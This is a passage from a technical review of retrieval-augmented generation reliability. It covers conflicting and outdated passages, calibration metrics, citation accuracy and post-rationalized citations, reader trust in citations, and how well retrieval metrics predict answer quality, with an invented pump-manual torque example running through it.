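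In GRAB-RAG, Setiawan's small models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but this result may not generalise. The models in *DeclineCraft*, many of them much larger, failed to abstain on nearly half of such questions, even after a search. The prompts probably account for much of this gap, since Setiawan restricted the models to the passages, while Thakur and colleagues also let them use knowledge from training. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that restricted the models to the retrieved text, the models declined many questions they could have answered.

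Larger models seem better at following an instruction about which source to trust, though the clearest difference in the 2026 test was between commercial and open-weight models. This ability is useful only where the model's memorized knowledge is reliable.

### When passages disagree

When retrieved passages contradict each other, the conflict is at least a sign that one of them may be wrong. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such conflicts. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Some documents disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, one gives 1963 as the birth year of Michael Jordan the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for Michael Jordan the professor. Others contain a planted error or are irrelevant. A response counted as correct only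 if it included every valid answer and no false one.

By this strict standard, Llama 3.3 70B got 32.6% right, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6% when given all the documents in one prompt. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

The models tended to give the answer that more documents supported. In a test with two valid answers, Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting the first and increased those supporting the second from one to three. Llama's score fell by up to 8%, as it more often left out the answer with less support. Adding up to three documents with the same false answer cut its score by 46%. In a company's files, the number of documents that support a figure is weak evidence that it is right. If revision 3 of a pump manual is in five project folders and revision 4 is in one, the outdated torque appears five times as often as the current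 one. Removing exact duplicates before retrieval would help, provided the software compares whole passages.

According to earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata cites, a model given conflicting passages tends to rely on the one that matches what it learned in training.

In Wang and colleagues' own method, separate copies of the model each answer from a single document. Another call to the model summarises the answers and the reasons for them, and the copies can then revise their answers over as many as three rounds. This raised Llama's score on RAMDocs only from 32.6% to 34.4%, but raised it from 27.3% to 43.1% on FaithEval, a dataset in which the documents conflict but only one answer is right.

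A debate of this kind can expose a weakly supported claim, but it cannot resolve a conflict between an outdated torque table and a current one. The copy that reads revision 3 can support 65 N·m with a clear heading, a clause number and the manufacturer's name, and nothing in either table explains why they differ.

### Editions, errata, drafts and national variants

In technical collections, conflicting passages are often all genuine. In the Node.js example from Huwiler and colleagues, the documentation for version 16 marks a function as deprecated, while earlier versions list it as experimental or stable. Each statement is true of its own version. A system that treated one of them as misinformation would discard a passage that another user needs.

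The pump firm might find four reasons for a disagreement about the same torque, and each calls for a different response:

| Source of the conflict | Invented example | What the system should do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded edition | Revision 3 gives 65 N·m, revision 4 gives 85 | Use the edition that applies to this pump | The edition of each passage and of the pump |
| Erratum | Revision 4 misprints 58 N·m, and a notice corrects it to 85 | Apply the correction | Which clause the notice corrects |
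| Draft | A draft of revision 5 proposes 90 N·m | Leave the draft out, or label it clearly | Whether anyone has approved the text |
| National variant | Pumps for one market use a different bolt that needs 80 N·m | Ask which market, or give both values | The market each passage covers |

An edition filter deals with the first of these but not with the erratum, because the misprint is in the right edition. Errata are also hard to retrieve. A notice that reads "In clause 7.2, for 58 read 85" does not mention torque, flange bolts or model B, so neither BM25 nor an embedding search is likely to rank it highly. If the notice is not retrieved, the model receives the misprinted table alone, and in that situation current models accept the error almost every time. The safest solution is to apply the correction during indexing, or at least to attach the notice to the clause it corrects so that the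 two are always retrieved together.

A rule that prefers the newest text will choose a draft over the revision in force whenever the draft is newer. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory systems, describes a method called ConflictRAG, which classifies conflicts as factual, temporal or matters of opinion and ranks sources by criteria such as authority and recency. A draft of revision 5 would score well on both because it comes from the manufacturer and is newer than anything in force. To tell that the draft is not in force, the system needs a record of approval, which the draft's text may not contain.

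Dalmia (2026) argues in *GVD* that organisations should be able to trace the history of each rule, including which version applied at a given time, what replaced it and who authorised the change. The proposed system reduces documents to individual rules and compares them in both directions to decide which documents are versions of each other. The two-way comparison prevents a short revision from being absorbed into a larger, unrelated set of documents. The system is designed for the common case of collections without reliable edition labels.

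Marking a passage as out of date is not enough if the retriever can still return it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* describes this problem in agents' memory stores and proposes checking, when the system reads a record, whether it is still current. The same check would suit the pump firm, which may withdraw a procedure before anyone rebuilds the index.

National variants resemble the two Michael Jordans because both answers are correct and the question doesn't specify which one is meant. A system that abstains here withholds two correct answers, and one that picks the better-supported value may give a technician the torque for a different variant of the pump. A better response would be to ask where the firm sold the pump, or to give both values with the market beside each. Either response requires the market label to be in the retrieved passages, because otherwise nothing in the model's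 input shows that the two figures apply to different pumps.

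## Stated confidence and citations in wrong answers

If the system picks the torque for the wrong market, the technician sees only the finished answer, with a figure, a citation and perhaps a stated confidence level. The wording does little to reveal the error, because "80 N·m" sounds as plausible as "85 N·m". That leaves the stated confidence and the citation as possible warnings.

### Measuring calibration

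A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare confidence with accuracy in each group *m*:

ECE = Σ (answers in group *m* / all answers) × |accuracy in group *m* − average confidence in group *m*|

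Suppose the pump system answers 20 questions and states one of two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.10 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The system answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly, so if it had stated 55% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the technician could not have told which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, AUROC is 0.55.

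### How retrieved passages affect confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence as a percentage. When the models were given passages from ordinary retrievers, their average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was between 0.41 and 0.58.

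To find the cause, the team gave the models one passage containing the answer, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory (supporting a false answer). The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over four question sets and three positions of the correct passage.

| Passages | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
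|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two contradictory | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Adding irrelevant or related passages raised the models' average confidence, even though the passages did not support the answer. The effect on expected calibration error (ECE) was modest, especially for the DeepSeek model.

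Contradictory passages did far more damage. Average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, so ECE must have jumped mainly because the answers got worse. Stated confidence also no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The test was harsh because it included two false passages and only one correct one, but outdated copies of a document can also outnumber the current one in a firm's files.

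Liu and colleagues propose three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own memory and set its confidence accordingly. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again answer from memory. To teach these rules, the team had each model generate 16 responses to every training question, judging each passage before answering. They used software to select about 2,000 responses in which the model judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and stated a confidence close to the truth, then trained the models on those responses.

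Training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.11 compared with a plain prompt. For Llama, it fell from 0.41 to 0.27. The reductions were larger with ordinary retrievers, at 0.15 with BM25 and 0.19 with a dense retriever. Putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about half of the average reduction, which is useful to operators who cannot train their model. Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points for three of the models but fell by about five points for Llama.

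The pump firm's model has no memory of the firm's torques, but a low stated confidence would still warn the technician that the passages conflict. The rules produce no such warning for a lone misprint, because nothing contradicts it. Liu and colleagues did not test larger models or specialist collections.

### When search improves confidence judgements

Each of the same four models was still better calibrated with either retriever than without any passages, when their average ECE was between 0.54 and 0.68.

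Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a much larger benefit from search. They took 300 sentences from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, whose authors label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time from memory and 89.3% with web search. Three educated people without expertise in climate science scored 36.2%.

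The main difference from *NOVA* is probably the quality of the evidence. Liu and colleagues planted false passages, while a web search for an IPCC statement can lead to the IPCC report itself. The report prints the label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so the model may sometimes have copied it instead of inferring it from the scientific evidence. Lacombe and colleagues credit access to the right evidence, but their test cannot distinguish that explanation from copying.

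The tasks also differ, because Gemini had to estimate how confident a panel of experts was rather than how likely its own answer was to be right. A model could do this perfectly and still be overconfident in its own answer about a torque value. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also far more capable than the four models in *NOVA*.

Longer reasoning did not make up for missing evidence. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning allowance and by 21.3% with an allowance of 384 tokens.

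### How a citation can fail

A citation should be a better safeguard than a confidence percentage, because the technician can open the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. A source can support the claim and still be the wrong one to use, as with the revision 3 torque table or the overruled law cited by legal products.

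The pump example shows four other ways a citation can fail:

| Failure | Invented example | How the technician could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The answer cites clause 7.9, but the manual ends at 7.8 | By looking for the clause |
| The source does not support the claim | The answer gives a torque and cites the tightening order | By reading the clause |
| The source supports only part of the claim | The answer gives 85 N·m "for all flange bolts", but the clause excludes stainless steel | By comparing every detail |
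| The model added the source afterwards | The model recalls 85 N·m from training, then cites the torque table | Not from the source, which gives the same figure |

### How often sources exist and support the claim

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test that writes medical questions and checks whether the cited sources support each statement in a model's answers. Its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Models without web access, such as Claude 2.1, gave working URLs only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not invent URLs, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement its references did not support.

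*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rate per response is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement does not count as fully supported.

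AI systems still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web addresses cited by ten commercial systems, all with search. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and some may have been real. In a separate test on experts' questions, medicine was among the worst fields. There, 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

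Invalid citations are the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. The fix is even simpler in a system with a fixed collection, because software can reject any citation to a passage the retriever did not return.

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is harder. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents that searched the web and wrote cited reports. A judge model then compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table shows five of the models.

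| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Seeing that a linked page is on the right subject therefore tells a reader little about whether it supports the claim. But the last column may make the citations look worse than they are. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the software applied it to all of them, including some it may not have been meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The agents searched the open web, so the rates may differ for a firm's own manuals.

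More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. Repeated searches helped agents on BrowseComp-Plus, where each task was to answer a single question. A long report combines facts from many pages, and Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up which fact came from which page.

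Chatbots that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in more of its replies than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% versus 84.7%) but was less accurate (85.0% versus 93.7%). Across six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, although with so few chatbots, only a very strong correlation could have been significant.

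### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested whether models add citations to their answers afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to give cited answers. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked the question again. The added words were usually just a name or short phrase, so they were not a good reason to cite that passage.

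Command R+ nevertheless cited the altered passage for the statement 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

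Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Counting citations to the altered passage anywhere in the new answer would be a misleading measure of post-rationalization. When the original answer already cited that passage for another sentence, the new answer cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but in the control, which lacked the copied words, it did so in 100% of cases.

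Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the study was too small to detect differences of less than about seven points.

These experiments show that a model can choose citations by matching words, but they do not show that the model answered from memory. It may have used the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. The pump firm could have the same problem even though its manuals are private. The torque tables in revisions 3 and 4 share nearly all their words, so a model could take 85 N·m from the right table and cite the other one.

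### Do readers check?

Citations can protect only the readers who check them, and most readers do not. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in its answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations that the software had taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no citations.

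Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Even this may overstate how carefully they read, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. Those who checked reported lower trust, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. If so, a plausible torque of 65 N·m is unlikely to prompt a check.

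*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw search answers on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. Ding's result may differ because the faults were more obvious there, since a citation from someone else's question is often visibly off the subject.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low, so better calibration may not help readers much unless they also learn how to use confidence indicators.

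Neither experiment involved professionals checking facts they needed for their work, and a technician looking up a bolt torque may be more careful than the participants were. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they checked the references that chatbots gave them and that this gave them a sense of security. They described checking the source's reliability and methods, but a reliable source may still not support the statement that cites it.

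## How well retrieval scores predict correct answers

Since readers check so few citations, operators have to catch most errors before a system goes into use. Scoring the retriever takes less work than checking finished answers, but a system can have an excellent retrieval score and still answer many questions wrongly.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, the binding international rules on the use of radio frequencies. In its best setting, the retriever was 97% accurate by the team's own measure, but GPT-4o answered only 70.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the system's help, compared with 59.0% without it.

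### What the 97% measures

Each test question comes with a reference text, the part of the regulations that supports the answer. El Kassimi and colleagues join the top-k passages into one text and compare it with the reference using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the retrieved text *R* and the reference *C*, then

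F1 = 2*L* / (*R* + *C*)

The maximum F1 for texts of these lengths is 2 × min(*R*, *C*) / (*R* + *C*). The retrieval counts as correct if its F1 is at least a fraction γ of that maximum. The team reports a threshold of 0.7, and interpreting this as the value of γ fits the results best.

The paper does not simplify this test, but the denominators cancel, which leaves

*L* ≥ 0.7 × min(*R*, *C*)

When the retrieved text is longer than the reference, the test therefore checks only whether 70% of the reference's words appear in it in the right order. Extra text isn't penalized, so a set of seven passages can pass even if six are irrelevant. The 97% measures a form of recall, not precision.

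A text can also pass the test with important words missing. If the reference were a 40-word clause from the pump manual, matching 28 of its words would be enough, and "85" might be among the other 12. Because the test allows gaps between matching words, common words such as "the" and "shall" can match anywhere, and such matches are more likely in a longer text.

The results closely follow the amount of retrieved text. In the table, this amount is passage length multiplied by *k*, ignoring overlap. The paper gives the lengths in words in one place and in characters in another.

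| Passage length × *k* | Total length | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 × 3 | 450 | 0% |
| 150 × 5 | 750 | 0% |
| 300 × 3 | 900 | 0% |
| 150 × 7 | 1,050 | 1% |
| 300 × 5 | 1,500 | 73% |
| 300 × 7 | 2,100 | 91% |
| 700 × 3 | 2,100 | 92% |
| 500 × 5 | 2,500 | 93% |
| 500 × 7 | 3,500 | 95% |
| 700 × 5 | 3,500 | 95% |
| 700 × 7 | 4,900 | 97% |

Settings with the same total length scored within a point of each other, however the text was divided. Scores jumped from 1% to 73% when the text grew by less than half. El Kassimi and colleagues conclude that the system needs enough context, which is reasonable because more text usually contains more of the answer, but so large a jump looks more like a length threshold than a sudden improvement in search.

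Answer accuracy did not rise with retrieval accuracy. The team varied passage length and the number of passages retrieved (*k*) with one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With passage length set to 700, retrieving five passages instead of three raised retrieval accuracy from 92% to 95%, while the share of correct answers went from 59% to 57%, a difference within the margin of error. Across all eight settings, the model answered between 54% and 59% of questions correctly.

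When the team gave GPT-4o the full documents without retrieval, it answered 59.6% of questions correctly, barely more than from memory. If the whole text reached the model, this set-up had perfect recall. A measure that ignores precision would therefore rank it above the retriever, even though the retriever improved accuracy far more.

### How many errors happened after "correct" retrieval?

The two headline figures put a lower limit on the errors that failed retrieval cannot explain. Even if every failed retrieval led to a wrong answer, the remaining wrong answers must have followed a retrieval that passed the test:

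P(wrong answer and retrieval passed) ≥ P(wrong answer) − P(retrieval failed) = 29.1% − 3% = 26.1%

That would be about nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The calculation assumes that both figures describe the same setting, but the paper does not give the number or length of the passages GPT-4o received. If it received five passages of 300, where retrieval accuracy was 73%, the limit would fall to 2.1 points.

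The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because the paper gives the rates of wrong answers and failed retrieval for the same passage length and *k*. With three passages of length 700, the model answered 41% of questions wrongly, while retrieval failed on 8%. So on at least 33% of questions, the model answered wrongly even though retrieval counted as correct.

These errors have two possible explanations besides a fault in the language model. The first is that the test is lenient and can pass a retrieval that lacks the answer, so some of the 33 points may be retrieval failures that the test did not detect.

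The second is the questions, which FLAN-T5-XXL, an older language model, generated from the regulations. A telecom version of Llama 3 8B filtered them for quality, and people then removed only the obviously illogical ones. One of the remaining questions lists "The end of 30 days from the end" as a possible answer.

Another question is which frequency band Resolution 166 identifies for high-altitude platform stations, which relay signals from the stratosphere. The answer key marks 27.0–27.5 GHz as correct and 25.25–27.5 GHz, which GPT-4o chose without retrieval, as wrong. But the title of ITU's *Resolution 166 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) gives the band as 24.25–27.5 GHz. None of the four options matches that band, and the option marked wrong covers more of it than the one marked correct. With retrieval, GPT-4o reported that its passages gave 25.25–27.0 GHz for signals to the station and 27.0–27.5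 GHz for signals from it. It then chose the option marked correct, which covers only signals from the station.

Faulty questions could account for all 26.1 points only if they made up more than a quarter of the test. Two poor examples aren't enough to show that they did, but the real share is unknown because the questions have had so little checking.

### Evidence lost on the way to the model

A system can also lose evidence between the retriever and the model. Many systems limit prompt length to save money or time, and cut or drop passages that do not fit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this loss on HotpotQA's multi-step questions. For 7,739 questions, the retriever placed every needed passage in the top five, but in 27% of these cases the answer was missing from the prompt after the system fitted the passages within the limit.

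Recall in the retriever's top five results explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. Adding a check of whether the answer's text was in the final prompt raised this to 25.7%. The check is partly circular because a model can hardly copy words it never received, but it is useful for the same reason. The 27% depends on how tight the limit is, so an operator with a generous limit would lose less.

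The pump firm could run the same check on its own test questions. If the system cuts off the end of a long torque table, the retriever still gets a perfect score, even though the table no longer includes the flange bolts.

### Equal scores with different distractors

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, held the retrieval score constant and varied only the irrelevant passages. They gave six models questions from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and four distractors. The distractors were either weak (distracting effect below 0.2) or strong (above 0.8). The table shows the share of correct answers.

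| Model | Four weak distractors | Four strong distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Precision, recall and nDCG are the same in both columns, but accuracy differs by 5.1 to 9.1 points. The largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

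Trappolini and colleagues propose a metric called UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain) that registers the difference. Each passage *p* first gets a utility score for the question *q*:

*u* = ±(1 − P(the model declines | *q*, *p*))

The sign is positive if the passage is relevant, so a passage that the model can readily use scores close to 1. The score of an irrelevant passage is its distracting effect with a minus sign. The scores for the top-k passages are then combined:

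UDCG = σ((sum of positive *u*) / *k* + γ × (sum of negative *u*) / *k*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here γ sets how much distraction counts, and the team used 1/3. (It has nothing to do with the γ in the radio test.)

A retriever might return model B's torque table, with a utility of 0.9, and four other passages. If the other four are about holidays and warranties and score −0.1 each, the sum inside the brackets is 0.18 − 0.027, and UDCG is 0.54. If they are torque tables for other pumps and score −0.9 each, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24, and UDCG is 0.49. Precision is 0.2 in both cases. The gap in UDCG looks small because possible scores run only from 0.42 to 0.73 with this γ, so the metric is better for comparing retrievers than for judging one on its own.

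To test the metric, the team drew ten random sets of five passages from the retriever's top 25 for each question. They ranked the sets by result, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last. They then compared this ranking with each metric's ranking using Spearman correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The table shows results averaged across the six models.

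| Question set | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| NoMIRACL | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| All five | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

UDCG predicted the results best on every set. Its overall lead over nDCG is ten points, or about 18%, although the paper reports a 36% improvement. Plain precision, which ignores order, already beat nDCG, and a more elaborate version of UDCG that weights each position separately did little better than the simple one. On BioASQ, the only specialist set, UDCG led precision by just three points.

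The study design favours all three metrics. Trappolini and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the set of passages included a relevant one, and half of the sets had none. Any metric that detects relevant passages will therefore predict much of the outcome by definition.

Only part of UDCG's advantage over precision comes from counting the distraction caused by irrelevant passages. On Natural Questions, ignoring those passages lowered UDCG's average correlation from 0.61 to 0.58, still above precision's 0.55. The rest of the gain came from scoring relevant passages on a scale instead of as simply relevant or not, since models can fail to use a relevant passage that is badly written or hard to follow.

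Distractors affected the share of wrong answers more than the share of correct ones. In a separate experiment, the team simulated a perfect reranker that chose the best five of 25 passages using either relevance labels or utility scores, both of which ranked every relevant passage above the irrelevant ones. Choosing by utility raised Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2% and cut its wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because the model abstained more often. For the other models, wrong answers fell by 40% to 54%. A firm that tracked only the share of correct answers would miss most of this improvement.

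UDCG needs the model's probability of declining to answer, which many commercial services do not provide, and its scores apply only to the model that produced them. It also depends on the relevance labels, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced for four of the five sets. If a judge labels the revision 3 torque table as relevant, UDCG will give the retriever a higher score for returning a convincing wrong answer.

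Scoring passages one at a time is also a problem because a passage's usefulness can depend on which others are present, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Relevance*, a tutorial on retrieval for language models. For example, clause 7.3 might give the torque for lubricated threads while another document defines "lubricated". A model that sees only one of them may decline to answer the question, so each gets a utility near zero, although together they answer it.

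### Scores that count covered facts

Retrieval scores predict answer quality better when they measure whether the retriever found the information the answer needs. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *Beyond Relevance*, studied systems that write reports or long answers from many documents. Assessors had listed the separate facts, called nuggets, that a good response should include. The team scored 15 retriever set-ups by the nuggets they found, ran each inside several complete systems, and measured the share of nuggets that appeared in the response with a supporting citation. All the systems used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

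Their main retrieval metric, α-nDCG, gives less credit for repeated facts. In its standard form, the gain from the passage at rank *i* is

gain(*i*) = Σ (1 − α)^(number of higher-ranked passages with the same fact), summed over the facts in the passage

The metric then discounts the gain by rank, as nDCG does. If α is 0.5 and the answer about flange bolts needs both the torque and the exception for stainless steel, a second passage that repeats the torque has a gain of 0.5, while one that adds the exception has a gain of 1.

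The table shows correlations between retrieval scores and nugget coverage in the responses for NeuCLIR, a set of 19 report requests answered from more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The first two columns compare individual requests, and the last two compare retriever set-ups by their averages over all requests.

| System | α-nDCG, by request | Relevance nDCG, by request | α-nDCG, averages | Relevance nDCG, averages |
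|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three searches | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten searches | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Iterative | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

For individual requests, counting facts was a clearly better predictor than counting relevant documents, which predicted almost nothing. A document can be relevant to a report without adding any fact to it. On a second benchmark with 55 shorter questions, ordinary nDCG did much better than on the first, probably because a single good document often holds the whole answer. Its correlations were 0.29 to 0.35, compared with 0.32 to 0.44 for α-nDCG.

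When Samuel and colleagues averaged over all the requests, the advantage of counting facts was less consistent. They write that coverage metrics substantially outperform relevance metrics on NeuCLIR, but relevance nDCG did as well as or slightly better than coverage metrics for two of the four systems. A retriever that finds relevant documents well usually also finds facts well, so over many requests either score can identify the better retriever.

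Retrieval scores predicted nugget coverage least well in the iterative system, which looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again. Its coverage depended less on the choice of retriever. With BM25 alone, the weakest retriever, it covered 49% of the nuggets, compared with 45% for the one-search system, but its best result was 57%, compared with 61% for the one-search system.

The correlations in the last two columns are imprecise because each is based on only 15 retriever set-ups. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.93 for the one-search system's 0.81, and from −0.26 to 0.70 for the iterative system's 0.29. The team tested only one iterative system, and only on NeuCLIR. The number of searches also does not fully explain the differences in correlation, because on the shorter questions the ten-search system's correlation between averages was 0.87, higher than the one-search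 system's 0.69.

In a test with videos, by contrast, better retrieval scores across ten retriever set-ups went with more accurate articles but lower coverage. The correlation between α-nDCG and coverage was −0.58. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the events, which were major news between 2015 and 2023, and used the videos mainly to confirm it.

Nugget coverage, like the recall measure in the *TelcoAI* test, does not penalise an answer for adding false statements. The study therefore shows that good retrieval leads to more complete answers, but provides little evidence about how many false statements they contain.

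### When lower recall seems harmless

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, found almost no link between recall and answer quality, but recall in this field means the share of the truly nearest embeddings that a search returns, whether or not those passages are relevant. Comparing a question with every embedding in a large index is slow, so most systems use approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) search, which checks only the likeliest candidates and misses some of the closest passages.

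One experiment simulated progressively worse retrieval on five question sets. It started with the ten nearest passages and replaced up to six with the next nearest, which lowered recall from 1.0 to as low as 0.4. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The table shows the range of two quality scores across all recall levels.

| Question set | BERTScore (0 to 1) | Grade from a language model (out of 10) |
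|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.75–0.76 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 0.76 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 0.80 | 8.66–8.73 |
| SciFact | 0.86–0.87 | 8.80–8.92 |
| NFCorpus | 0.81–0.84 | 8.71–8.83 |

The scores barely changed. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis argue that the replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the originals. They recommend tuning a search by distance instead of recall, which would take much less computation. On a separate set of benchmarks, reaching 0.95 on recall took 1.9 to 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on their distance measure, depending on the search method.

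However, these scores probably would not have registered errors. BERTScore compares the words of two answers through their embeddings, so, like the similarity score in the Cessna test, it would barely change if a torque value were wrong. The language model's grades stayed between 8.66 and 9.19 on every set, which leaves little room to separate good answers from bad ones. For SciFact and NFCorpus, the same Llama model wrote the reference answers using the ten nearest passages, so the test measured consistency and could not detect a mistake that appeared in both answers.

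The comparison also needed a baseline that was certain to fail, such as answers written from random passages. The steady grades would be good evidence that lower recall did no harm if those answers had scored 4 out of 10, but not if they had scored 9. The simulated losses were mild in one respect, since four of the ten nearest passages always remained. If those were the top four, the best passage was always in the prompt.

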